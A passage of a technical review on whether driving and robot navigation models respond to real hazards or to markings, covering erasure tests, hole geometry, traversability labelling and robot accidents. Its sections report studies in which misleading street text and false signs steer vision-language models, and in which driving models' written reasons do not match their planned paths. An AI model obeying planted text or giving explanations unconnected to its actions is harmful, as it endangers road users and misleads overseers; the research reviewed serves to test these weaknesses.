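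Even when an edit is clean, its effect has to be compared with the effects of other edits. Oh and Lee (2026), in *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason*, showed accident videos to models that choose between stopping, slowing down and keeping speed. They masked either the object that caused the accident, an irrelevant object or a patch of background. One version of Qwen2.5-VL changed its decision in 45.7% of cases when the cause was masked, 45.7% for an irrelevant object and 45.8% for background. Without the other two figures, the first would have looked like strong evidence that the model was responding to the cause. Human volunteers changed their decisions mainly when the cause was masked.

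The shifts in Counter-nuScenes would be easier to interpret with a comparable control, such as erasing an equally large patch of empty road. Panda and colleagues also gave Alpamayo a single still image from the front camera and blanked the others, although the model normally receives a short history of images from several cameras. That unfamiliar input may have caused some of its odd responses.

None of these tests is closed-loop, meaning that no car carries out the plan. A half-metre shift in the plan might disappear when the system next replans, or it might grow as the car drives on. A simulator can show which happens, which is one reason to keep using benchmarks such as Fail2Drive, which includes printed walls.

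### The missing test

No study described here erased a curb or a lane line from a real image and left the hazard beside it. This gap is serious because lane paint mattered at Mountain View and a missing curb mattered in Phoenix. There is still no direct measurement of how much a model that drives from real images depends on either cue.

Some tests cannot show whether a system would react differently to a hazard if the lane markings were changed. *ExceptionDrive* (2026) adds hazards to nuScenes images and instructs the image editor to preserve the lane markings and the shape of the road. This is sensible for testing reactions to hazards, but it means that every hazard appears among intact markings.

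There are probably practical reasons too. Common object detectors find compact objects such as cars and people, while a curb runs across the whole image and often appears in several cameras. Anyone who erases it also has to decide what the ground should look like without it. Lane paint should be easier to erase because it is flat, casts no shadow and has ordinary asphalt on both sides.

A researcher could choose scenes with an oncoming car beyond the centre line, erase the line from every frame from every camera, and measure how close the planned path comes to the car. For comparison, the researcher would also erase the car but keep the line, and separately repaint a strip of bare asphalt in the images, the same size as the line.

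Driving on an unmarked street is a weaker test. *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) tested a learned steering network on a 450-metre public street with parked cars and no lane markings. The network had no lane paint to follow, but it may have used the curb or the parked cars instead, and it was not tested on the same street with markings for comparison.

The same problem arises when two conventions conflict. In one roadworks scene from *DriveMA* (2026), cones mark out a temporary lane close to a double yellow line. The DriveMA model planned a path down the middle of the temporary lane, while another model, RAP, kept closer to the cones on the left. The paper suggests that DriveMA adapts to the roadworks rather than rigidly following the painted lines. Without a copy of the image with the yellow line removed, it is hard to say whether the line affected either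 model.

### False lines and false signs

Researchers have studied adding markings more than removing them, partly because a misleading marking is also a security problem. Tests that add markings measure *a*(0, 1), the response to a convention when the hazard or instruction it normally stands for is absent.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the Robustness of Autonomous Driving to Environmental Illusions*, studied accidental false markings, such as shadows, reflections and tyre marks that resemble lane lines. Most of their images are not real photographs but come from 94 scenes rendered in the CARLA simulator. Lane-detection programs lost 5.27% of their accuracy on average, and 7.20% with shadows. Driving models that answer questions about the scene lost only 2.03% on the main score, but a model can describe a road correctly and still plan a bad path.

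In closed-loop simulation, openpilot and a language-based driving model called LMDrive made wrong decisions that led to crashes. The accuracy figures do not separate cases of following a false line from cases of losing a real one, and the two problems would need different fixes. Zhang and colleagues trained the lane detectors on hard examples, which improved them by about 4%.

Tests that add signs are harder to interpret, because a car should stop at a stop sign even if nothing is coming. When Gagvani and colleagues' network slowed for an added stop sign, it was behaving correctly. Adding text that no driver is supposed to obey is a better test.

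*If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (2026) describes edited street pictures given to a vision-language model that outputs driving commands. In one picture, the model turned right because of the text in an advertisement. In another, it followed an instruction to drive forward despite a "Road Closed" sign, but stopped at the closure when a safeguard was added. To avoid both errors, the model has to distinguish official instructions from other writing in the street, so giving all signs more or less weight would not be enough. These are single examples and don't measure how often such errors happen.

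In *CHAI* (2025), a drone in a simulated city had to choose a roof to land on. A false written sign on the hazardous roof led it to choose that roof in 92% of runs, despite the visible danger. The paper reports that misleading signs also changed driving models' decisions.

Adding text to a driving video can affect a model's decision even when the text does not mention a hazard. Oh and Lee added text to ordinary driving videos in which no accident happened. One version of Qwen2.5-VL wrongly chose to stop or slow down in 25% of the unaltered videos, 33% of those with text about a hazard and 28% of those with neutral text. For a version trained to reason about how an accident could have been avoided, the figures were 69%, 72% and 79%. Neutral text therefore affected the second version more than false warnings did, and adding any text may have disrupted its decisions.

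### A pedestrian in the path

Researchers can also add the hazard and leave the markings unchanged. In *ReactBench-AD*, Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues (2026) placed a computer-rendered pedestrian or stationary car on the path the recorded car later took, between half a second and two seconds ahead. They changed only the pixels of the object and its shadow, in every camera view and frame where it would appear, so a model had no invented background to react to. An ordinary object detector found the added objects in 99.3% of the front-camera pictures.

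They tested six models on two collections of real recordings, in which the car was moving at 5 to 40 km/h. They measured each model's gain as the share of its plans that were safe minus the share that would have been safe if it had ignored the object. With a pedestrian, four of the six models gained at most about 2 percentage points. Alpamayo 1.5 had the best result, gaining 36 points on Nvidia's own recordings with a pedestrian standing two seconds ahead, but 62% of its plans were still unsafe. Leaving out the scenes where even hard braking could not have prevented a collision barely changed the gains.

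In a parallel study summarised by Theodoridis and colleagues, Yang and colleagues instead erased pedestrians near the car's path and found that driving models had rarely been avoiding them.

These models score well on ordinary recordings, where people seldom appear two seconds ahead of a moving car, so reacting to people in the way explains little of their performance. They could be relying on the lane paint, the car's own speed or the route instruction, but we cannot tell which from these results.

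Theodoridis and colleagues repaired the weakness fairly easily in one model, ReCogDrive, by retraining only the part that produces the path, using edited scenes. The model then braked hard for hazards, including kinds of object it had not trained on and hazards in unedited recordings. The image-processing part had not changed, so it was probably already passing on enough information about the hazard.

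### Why a written reason is not enough

When Theodoridis and colleagues inserted a pedestrian into camera images, the Alpamayo models named the hazard in their written reasoning but mostly failed to act on it. Naming a hazard is therefore poor evidence that the hazard affected the path. A model could also brake because of a cone but write about a pedestrian.

One cause is that some of these models produce both the text and the path from the same processed image, and the path does not explicitly depend on the text. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a survey of the field, describes such designs. A model could then produce text that correctly mentions a pedestrian on a crosswalk but wrongly gives the pedestrian as the reason for braking, when the crosswalk triggered it.

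Manalu and colleagues tested the connection between a model's written reasons and its path by erasing from the image the object that the model gave as its reason. They erased 157 objects named by Alpamayo-1.5, 164 named by the earlier Alpamayo-R1 and 104 named by another model, AutoVLA. The models never wrote as if the erased object were still there, so their written reasons depended on the image. But the new path did not always match the new text. In one scene, Alpamayo-1.5 first wrote that it would move right because of a stopped truck. After the truck was erased, it wrote that it would move left because of a vehicle entering from the right, but its path stayed about the same.

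Manalu and colleagues give examples of such mismatches but do not report how often they occur overall. They could erase only single, removable objects, which probably excludes most curbs and lane lines. Their main results also do not separate signs and cones from vehicles and people.

They also compared the direction given in each model's text with the side its path ended on. AutoVLA's path matched its text in 187 of 202 scenes on one dataset, while Alpamayo-1.5's matched in only 71 of 155. The second figure may exaggerate the problem, because an Alpamayo model often writes about a small sideways move within a lane, and on a bend the road can carry the car several metres to the other side. The instructions for labelling driving behaviour in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) include a warning about this and recommend comparing the path with the lane markings.

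A more direct test is to leave the picture alone and change the text before the model produces its path. Some models react to any change of wording, so Manalu and colleagues subtracted the effect of a harmless paraphrase:

effect = shift after the edit − shift after a paraphrase.

The table compares two edits with the effect of blanking the cameras. AutoVLA and the Alpamayo models used Nvidia's recordings, and ORION used nuScenes.

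| Model | Text deleted | Decision rewritten | Cameras blanked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 0.01 m | 0.64 m | 3.28 m |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 0.22 m | 0.48 m | 3.24 m |
| AutoVLA | 0.67 m | 0.26 m | 2.58 m |
| ORION | 0.18 m | −0.02 m | 2.41 m |

For AutoVLA and ORION, having text mattered more than its content. Changing ORION's written decision had no more effect than rewording it. The content did affect Alpamayo-1.5, but only about a fifth as much as blanking the cameras did.

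Other studies of Alpamayo-1.5 disagree about how much its reasoning text affects its driving. *CausalDriveBench* (2026) gave it contradictory reasons, such as emergency braking and hard acceleration, got nearly identical paths, and calls the reasoning "ornamental". *VLADriveBench* (2026) found a strong effect on empty roads in CARLA. When the text mentioned a vehicle that was not there, the car travelled 20.1 metres less in 5.9 seconds than it otherwise would have.

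The difference may come from the images. Alpamayo was not built for simulated ones, and an empty road gives it little to base a plan on, so it may rely more on the text. *CausalDriveBench* offers some support for this, because a second model it tested, OpenREAD, responded to the text only when given no images. If so, the written reason affects the plan least on an ordinary street, where a passenger would be most likely to trust it.

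A sudden change in a driving model's written explanation can still be a useful warning sign for engineers. *Lost in Fog* (2026) corrupted a model's images with fog, noise and changed lighting. The model's path moved by 21.8 metres on average when the explanation changed, and by 4.1 metres when it stayed the same. The corrupted images could easily have caused both changes, so this does not show that the explanation controls the path.

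Erasing a pedestrian from the image and looking at the new path is a better way to find out whether a car is braking for that pedestrian than reading the model's explanation. But this test can mislead when a scene contains several reasons to stop. Panda and colleagues mention a person on a crosswalk in front of two red lights. Erasing only the person or one of the lights might leave the plan unchanged, even though the model responds to all three. To learn whether the person alone is enough to stop the car, a tester would also have to erase the lights and the crosswalk, separately and together.

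## Robots away from roads: holes, drops and rough ground

Robots that explore caves, cross fields or patrol the steps of an office complex often have no curb, line, cone or sign to steer by, so they must judge the ground. The hardest dangers for them are *negative obstacles*, which lie below ground level, such as holes, ditches and drops. A robot's sensors can usually detect a rail long before they can detect the drop behind it, so a network trained where drops have rails could easily learn to avoid the rail rather than the drop.

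### Why a hole is harder to detect than a post

Put a sensor at height *h* above flat ground, with a hole of width *w* ahead of it whose near edge is at distance *d*. For small angles, measured in radians, the line from the sensor to the near edge slopes down at about *h*/*d*, and the line to the far edge at about *h*/(*d* + *w*). The hole fills the angle between the two lines:

*h*/*d* − *h*/(*d* + *w*) = *hw* / (*d*(*d* + *w*)).

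If the sensor is 1 metre up, a hole 1 metre wide and 10 metres away fills about 0.5 degrees (1/110 of a radian) of its vertical view. A post 1 metre high at the same distance fills about 5.7 degrees, eleven times as much.

| Distance | Hole 1 m wide | Post 1 m high | Depth of far wall in view |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m | 1.9° | 11.3° | 20 cm |
| 10 m | 0.5° | 5.7° | 10 cm |
| 20 m | 0.14° | 2.9° | 5 cm |

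The last column comes from similar triangles. The sensor's line of sight over the near edge keeps falling at a slope of *h*/*d*, so it meets the far wall at a depth of *hw*/*d*. From 10 metres away, the sensor can measure only the top 10 centimetres of that wall, so it can't tell a shallow rut from a mine shaft. To see the bottom of a hole 1 metre deep, the sensor has to be within a metre of the edge.

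Higher speed makes holes much harder to detect in time. Stopping distance grows with roughly the square of speed, and the angle a hole fills in the robot's view shrinks with roughly the square of distance. If a robot doubles its speed, a hole at the point where it must start braking fills about a sixteenth of the angle it did before, while a post fills about a quarter. Hines, Stepanas and colleagues (2020) note in *Virtual Surfaces and Attitude Aware Planning and Behaviours for Negative Obstacle Navigation* that vehicles moving at any appreciable speed often cannot detect holes and drops until they are too close to stop.

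Distant potholes are also hard to identify in dashcam pictures, where they appear only as indistinct dark patches that software can confuse with shadows, according to *iWatchRoad* (2025). A rail or cone is larger in the image and has a regular shape, so, like a curb, it is probably easier to learn to recognize than the drop it marks. This is a prediction from the geometry, and none of the studies described here tested it by removing the rail from a drop.

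### Learning which ground is passable

Engineers call ground that a robot can safely cross *traversable*, and they have three main ways of teaching a network to recognise it.

The first method is to have people label pictures. This is slow, and the labellers may have to decide what is passable without knowing which robot will use their labels. *Towards Capability-Aware Traversability Navigation for Unstructured Environments* (2026) describes a network that takes the type of robot into account. Given the same scene, it marked mainly flat ground as passable for a wheeled robot but added stairs and rough ground for a legged one. Speed can matter too. In a field trial for *Learning When to Jump for Off-road Navigation* (2026), a planner made an off-road vehicle accelerate and jump a ditch. With settings that simulated a slower vehicle, the same planner went around the ditch, so a single label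 for "ditch" would have been wrong for one of the two vehicles. The planner treated a tall metal fence as impassable at every speed.

The labels that take the least human effort come from ground a robot or person has already crossed, because software can mark whatever the wheels or feet touched as passable. *Learning Off-Road Terrain Traversability with Self-Supervisions Only* (2023) points out that these data contain only examples of passable ground. A robot cannot collect examples of impassable ground without risking damage to itself, which *TE-NeXt* (2024) gives as a reason to look for other kinds of label. ALVINN had the same limitation when it learned to steer by a ditch, since its driver never drove into one.

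A network trained this way may learn what a path looks like, and one labelling method does this openly. The *STONE Dataset* (2026) describes each small block of ground along a robot's route by three measurements of its shape. The software computes their mean *μ* and covariance *Σ*, and then scores any other block, with measurements *x*, by its distance from the typical path:

*D*² = (*x* − *μ*)ᵀ *Σ*⁻¹ (*x* − *μ*).

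If *D*² is below a threshold (about 7.8 for a 95% confidence region), the software labels the block "potentially traversable". This is a sensible way to generalize from a few tracks to a whole landscape, but it measures how closely the ground resembles the route, not how dangerous it is. A harmless slope fails if it is steeper than anything the driver chose, and a thin crust over a hole passes.

Tests can have the same gap. One evaluation in the capability-aware study averaged the network's passability ratings only over ground that robots had successfully crossed. A network that rated everything as passable, cliffs included, would get a perfect score.

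The third source is the robot's own motion. *Fast Traversability Estimation for Wild Visual Navigation* (2023) lists earlier systems that learned from footholds, from the sound of driving on different surfaces and from motion sensors. These signals can show that gravel is rougher than asphalt, but only where the robot has already been. They also give no warning of a drop, because a concrete platform has good grip and causes no vibration right up to its edge. One robot in the survey used its bumper to label whatever it hit as impassable. That works for walls, but the first fall might destroy a robot that tried to learn about cliffs this way.

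### A forest with unfamiliar obstacles

*Off-Road Navigation via Implicit Neural Representation of Terrain Traversability* (Jia, Li and How, 2025) tested in simulation what happens when a robot meets something its drivers always avoided. The training data came from about 1,600 seconds of driving through grassland and forest, in which the robot occasionally ran into small rocks and bushes but avoided trees and other large obstacles.

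The paper that introduces TRAIL compares it with two other systems. WayFASTER learns to predict traction, which is the robot's actual speed divided by its commanded speed. The other, called Geometry in the paper, evaluates the ground by its steps, slopes and curvature. TRAIL uses camera and lidar data to predict the height of the ground, and it also predicts how much the robot will shake. It plans a path using the heights, then adjusts the path and speed to reduce the shaking.

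Each system drove each of eight forest paths three times, with a limit of 60 seconds per run. The table groups the paths in pairs, so each figure is out of six runs.

| Main difficulty | WayFASTER | Geometry | TRAIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree and tall grass | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Tall grass | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| Fallen log, grass and bushes | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Rocks under leaves | 0 | 2 | 6 |
| Total out of 24 | 9 | 15 | 23 |

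WayFASTER treated the tree as passable and failed every run in the first group. Jia and colleagues attribute this to the lack of similar examples in training. The data contained no trees because the driver had avoided them.

The geometric method did not depend on where the robot had driven, but it treated tall grass as an obstacle. On one path, a robot using it took 44 seconds and travelled 24 metres to reach a goal that a robot using TRAIL reached in 11.5 seconds and 11.4 metres. In a separate grassland test, the geometric method could not distinguish a rock from the grass around it, and with the standard settings the robot drove straight over the rock.

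TRAIL also had a different planner, so better perception may not explain all of its lead. Jia and colleagues also wrote their own version of Geometry because the original code was not public. The obstacles were trees, logs and rocks, so the results may not apply to drops, where height is much harder to measure.

### Painting in the missing obstacles

When driving provides no examples of danger, researchers can make some. In *SyNeT*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) used image generators to add objects to the ground in training pictures, and labelled those objects impassable. They altered 20% of the training pictures for two existing learning methods and tested the resulting networks on a public off-road dataset. The table shows the share of impassable pixels that each network wrongly classified as passable.

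| Method | Real pictures, before | Real pictures, after | Added objects, before | Added objects, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LORT | 10.0% | 8.7% | 11.7% | 10.3% |
| V-STRONG | 9.7% | 8.3% | 13.3% | 9.7% |

The improvement on pictures with added objects could partly come from the network learning to recognise traces left by the generator. Crudely drawn objects worked at least as well in training as carefully selected ones, which is consistent with this explanation. But the network also made fewer errors on unaltered pictures with human labels, so it must have learned something more general. LORT's share of passable pixels wrongly marked impassable also fell, from 11% to 3%.

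Kim and colleagues added rocks, logs and tree stumps to off-road scenes, and boxes, bicycles, animals and people to other scenes. All of these stand above the ground, so a network trained on them could learn that anything sticking up is dangerous and still treat a pit as a patch of dark soil. Adding holes to the pictures would be a natural next step, but a generator would have to draw the far wall correctly, because that is the only part of a hole a camera can record from a distance.

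### Measuring the drop directly

The direct remedy is to measure the shape of the ground with a downward-pointing lidar or other range sensor, and to keep the robot off ground that falls away too steeply. The sensor cannot measure the region hidden behind the edge, so the robot also needs a rule for ground it has not measured.

Hines and colleagues developed one for robots in an underground robotics contest run by DARPA, the US defence research agency. Their map fills the hidden region with a *virtual surface*, the shallowest slope that the measurements allow. For an edge at distance *d*, this slope is about *h*/*d*, so it gets steeper as the robot approaches. If the robot can handle slopes up to an angle *θ*, it can rule the drop out only when

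*d* < *h* / tan *θ*.

A robot with a sensor 1 metre up and a limit of 30 degrees has to come within 1.7 metres of the edge. A robot that can handle steeper slopes has to go closer, to within 1 metre if its limit is 45 degrees.

They compared this rule with two simpler ones in simulation, using a trench that the robot had to avoid and a ramp that it had to drive down. They ran each rule ten times on the trench and ten times on the ramp.

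| Treatment of unmeasured ground | Stayed out of the trench | Reached the goal down the ramp |
|---|---|---|
| Always impassable | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Always passable | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Shallowest possible slope | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

The first simple rule made the robot safe but useless at the ramp. Under the second, the robot drove into the trench in about five seconds. The virtual surface worked in both places. The simulated ground was smoother than real ground. In field trials, a real robot planned a route off a cliff, but backed away once it was close enough to find the slope too steep.

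That approach is itself dangerous. The map took seconds to update, so a robot could drive over the edge before the map showed it. In many tests, the robot ended up on a slope where it could not move without sliding towards the drop. If a robot brakes at 2 metres per second squared, detects the drop from 1 metre away and takes half a second to react, it can travel at about 1.2 metres a second and still stop in time. A two-second delay lowers that limit to just under 0.5 metres a second. Range sensors can therefore protect a delivery robot at walking pace, but a car on a fast road needs some other warning.

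*STEP* (2023), which describes another system from the same contest, reports many false alarms when software treated every gap in the lidar data as a hole. A robot turning a corner into a new room, for example, reported holes wherever the lidar had not yet scanned. The developers added a check that the robot had scanned the area from several positions and for long enough. This should reduce false stops, but it delays the response to a real hole.

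Tall grass can hide a real obstacle from a sensor and also make it detect a drop that isn't there. In a trial for *Mapless, Stabilizing, and Anti-Stuck Flipper Control for Articulated Tracked Robots* (2026), a log lay hidden in grass that the lidar could not penetrate. One controller treated the gap in the grass above the log as a drop and lowered the robot's front flippers to climb down. The flippers slid under the log, and the robot got stuck. A second controller, which did not use a map, crossed without trouble.

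Water may absorb the lidar's laser light and return no signal. Hines and colleagues warn that a robot at the edge of a platform above water could have no data about the surface below, and that their lidar's software could not reliably identify the missing beams. By contrast, the Waymo car in San Antonio detected the flood it entered.

The position of the sensor also matters. *REASAN* (2025) describes a four-legged robot with a lidar above its head that avoided obstacles 34 centimetres high but not one of 30 centimetres, which was below the lidar's view. Adding low-cost sensors can help. In *Quadruped Obstacle Avoidance and Footstep Planning with Distributed Low-cost Time-of-Flight Sensors* (2026), short-range sensors gave a walking robot enough detail to cross three railway sleepers, each 13 centimetres high, without falling. Small errors matter more at gaps than at raised obstacles like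 these. For the humanoid robot in *UniPoint* (2026), errors of a few centimetres at the edges of a lidar-based map caused failures on gaps, stepping stones and balance beams.

### Dangers with no shape

Some dangers are too flat for a range sensor to detect. In *What the Elevation Map Cannot See*, Yao, Liu and colleagues (2026) had a humanoid robot walk across floors scattered with boxes, bottles, phones and water spills. One version of its software used only depth measurements, and another also used colour images. A simulated expert with perfect maps had trained both, so neither had to infer danger from travelled paths.

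On the real robot, the depth-only version touched a phone or a spill in all 15 runs, while the version with colour did so in two. The colour version also completed eight runs without touching anything, falling or leaving the corridor; the depth-only version completed none. Fifteen runs is a small sample, but the difference is large. In simulation, colour made little difference to how often the robot hit boxes and crates, which depth can already detect.

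Geometric checks therefore need some knowledge of what things are. Vision-language models could in principle supply it, since they have learned from far more pictures than any robot could collect. *EmbodiSafety* (2026) tests whether they recognise dangers that arise from ordinary tasks, such as carrying a liquid near electrical equipment, where the model has to recognise the danger from the combination of objects and not from a warning sign. A model gets credit for a complete decision only if it chooses the right kind of response, identifies the risk and proposes a workable next step. One set of questions covers immediate decisions, and another covers hazards that develop while the robot works.

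*EmbodiSafety* found safety weaknesses across the sixteen models it tested. Training on examples from a set of 40,000 improved two small models, Qwen3.5-2B and Qwen3.5-4B, on both sets of questions, so the weaknesses came at least partly from a lack of suitable examples. Scoring the parts of a decision together is the right standard for a robot, because driving models have named a pedestrian in their written reasoning and then failed to brake. The standard is strict, since a model that got each of the three parts right 90% of the time, independently, would get only 73% of decisions fully right.

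*HazardArena* (2026) comes closer to an intervention test. It tests vision-language-action models on paired safe and unsafe versions of a scene. The models behaved unsafely across seven categories of hazard, and did so again on a real robot arm. The paper attributes this to training that concentrates on carrying out actions. In the notation used for curbs, these pairs compare *a*(1, 0) with *a*(0, 0), a scene with the hazard and one without it. Testing a wet floor with and without its yellow warning stand would supply the other comparison, and show whether a model that avoids the floor is responding to the water or only to the stand.

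Frame rate also limits how well models detect hazards. *HomeSafe-Bench* (2026) found that models detected unsafe actions in household videos best at about five frames a second. Slower sampling missed brief hazards, and faster sampling added noise. At five frames a second, a robot moving at 1 metre a second travels 20 centimetres between frames, which could be enough for its wheels to reach a step.

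### The robot in the fountain

On 17 July 2017, a Knightscope K5 security robot ended up in a fountain at Washington Harbour, an office complex in Washington, D.C. The 300-pound (136-kilogram) robot had reportedly fallen down steps into the water (HuffPost, *This Robot Was Meant To Patrol An Office Building*, 2017).

The evidence suggests that the security robot fell into the fountain because it skidded on uneven ground, not because it couldn't recognise a drop without a railing. Five days after the accident, Engadget's *Drowned security robot wasn't a victim of foul play* (2017) reported that nobody had pushed the robot and that it was supposed to follow a set route away from danger, but the cause was still unknown. A week later, Keating (2017), in *The 'suicidal robot' that drowned in a fountain didn't kill itself*, reported Knightscope's explanation, based on data from the robot's recorder.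 The robot had skidded on a "loose brick surface" after an algorithm failed to detect the uneven ground. The company said it had been mapping the grounds at the time.

This account comes from the manufacturer, Knightscope, which had an interest in presenting the fall as an isolated accident. If the account is right, the robot misjudged the ground, but nothing suggests that a missing marking was the cause. The robot could have measured the steps perfectly and still slid down them. Learning from slips might not have helped either, because a loss of traction can be detected only once the wheels have begun to slip. A route further from the steps would have left more room for a skid. A rail across the top would have stopped the robot whatever its software had detected, but it would also have blocked people from using the steps.

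Recognising danger was even less of a factor in a more recent accident, on 15 January 2026, when a train in Miami destroyed a delivery robot made by Coco Robotics. The company told Fox Business that the robot had suffered "a rare hardware failure while crossing railroad tracks" (*SEE IT*). A witness said it had been stuck there for about 15 minutes, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Caught on camera* (2026). Coco also said that its robots crossed those tracks several times a day and that people monitored them in real time, according to Futurism's *On the Rails*. Recognising the tracks does not help a robot that cannot move, so the useful safeguards are a quick way to remove it and a way to warn the railway.
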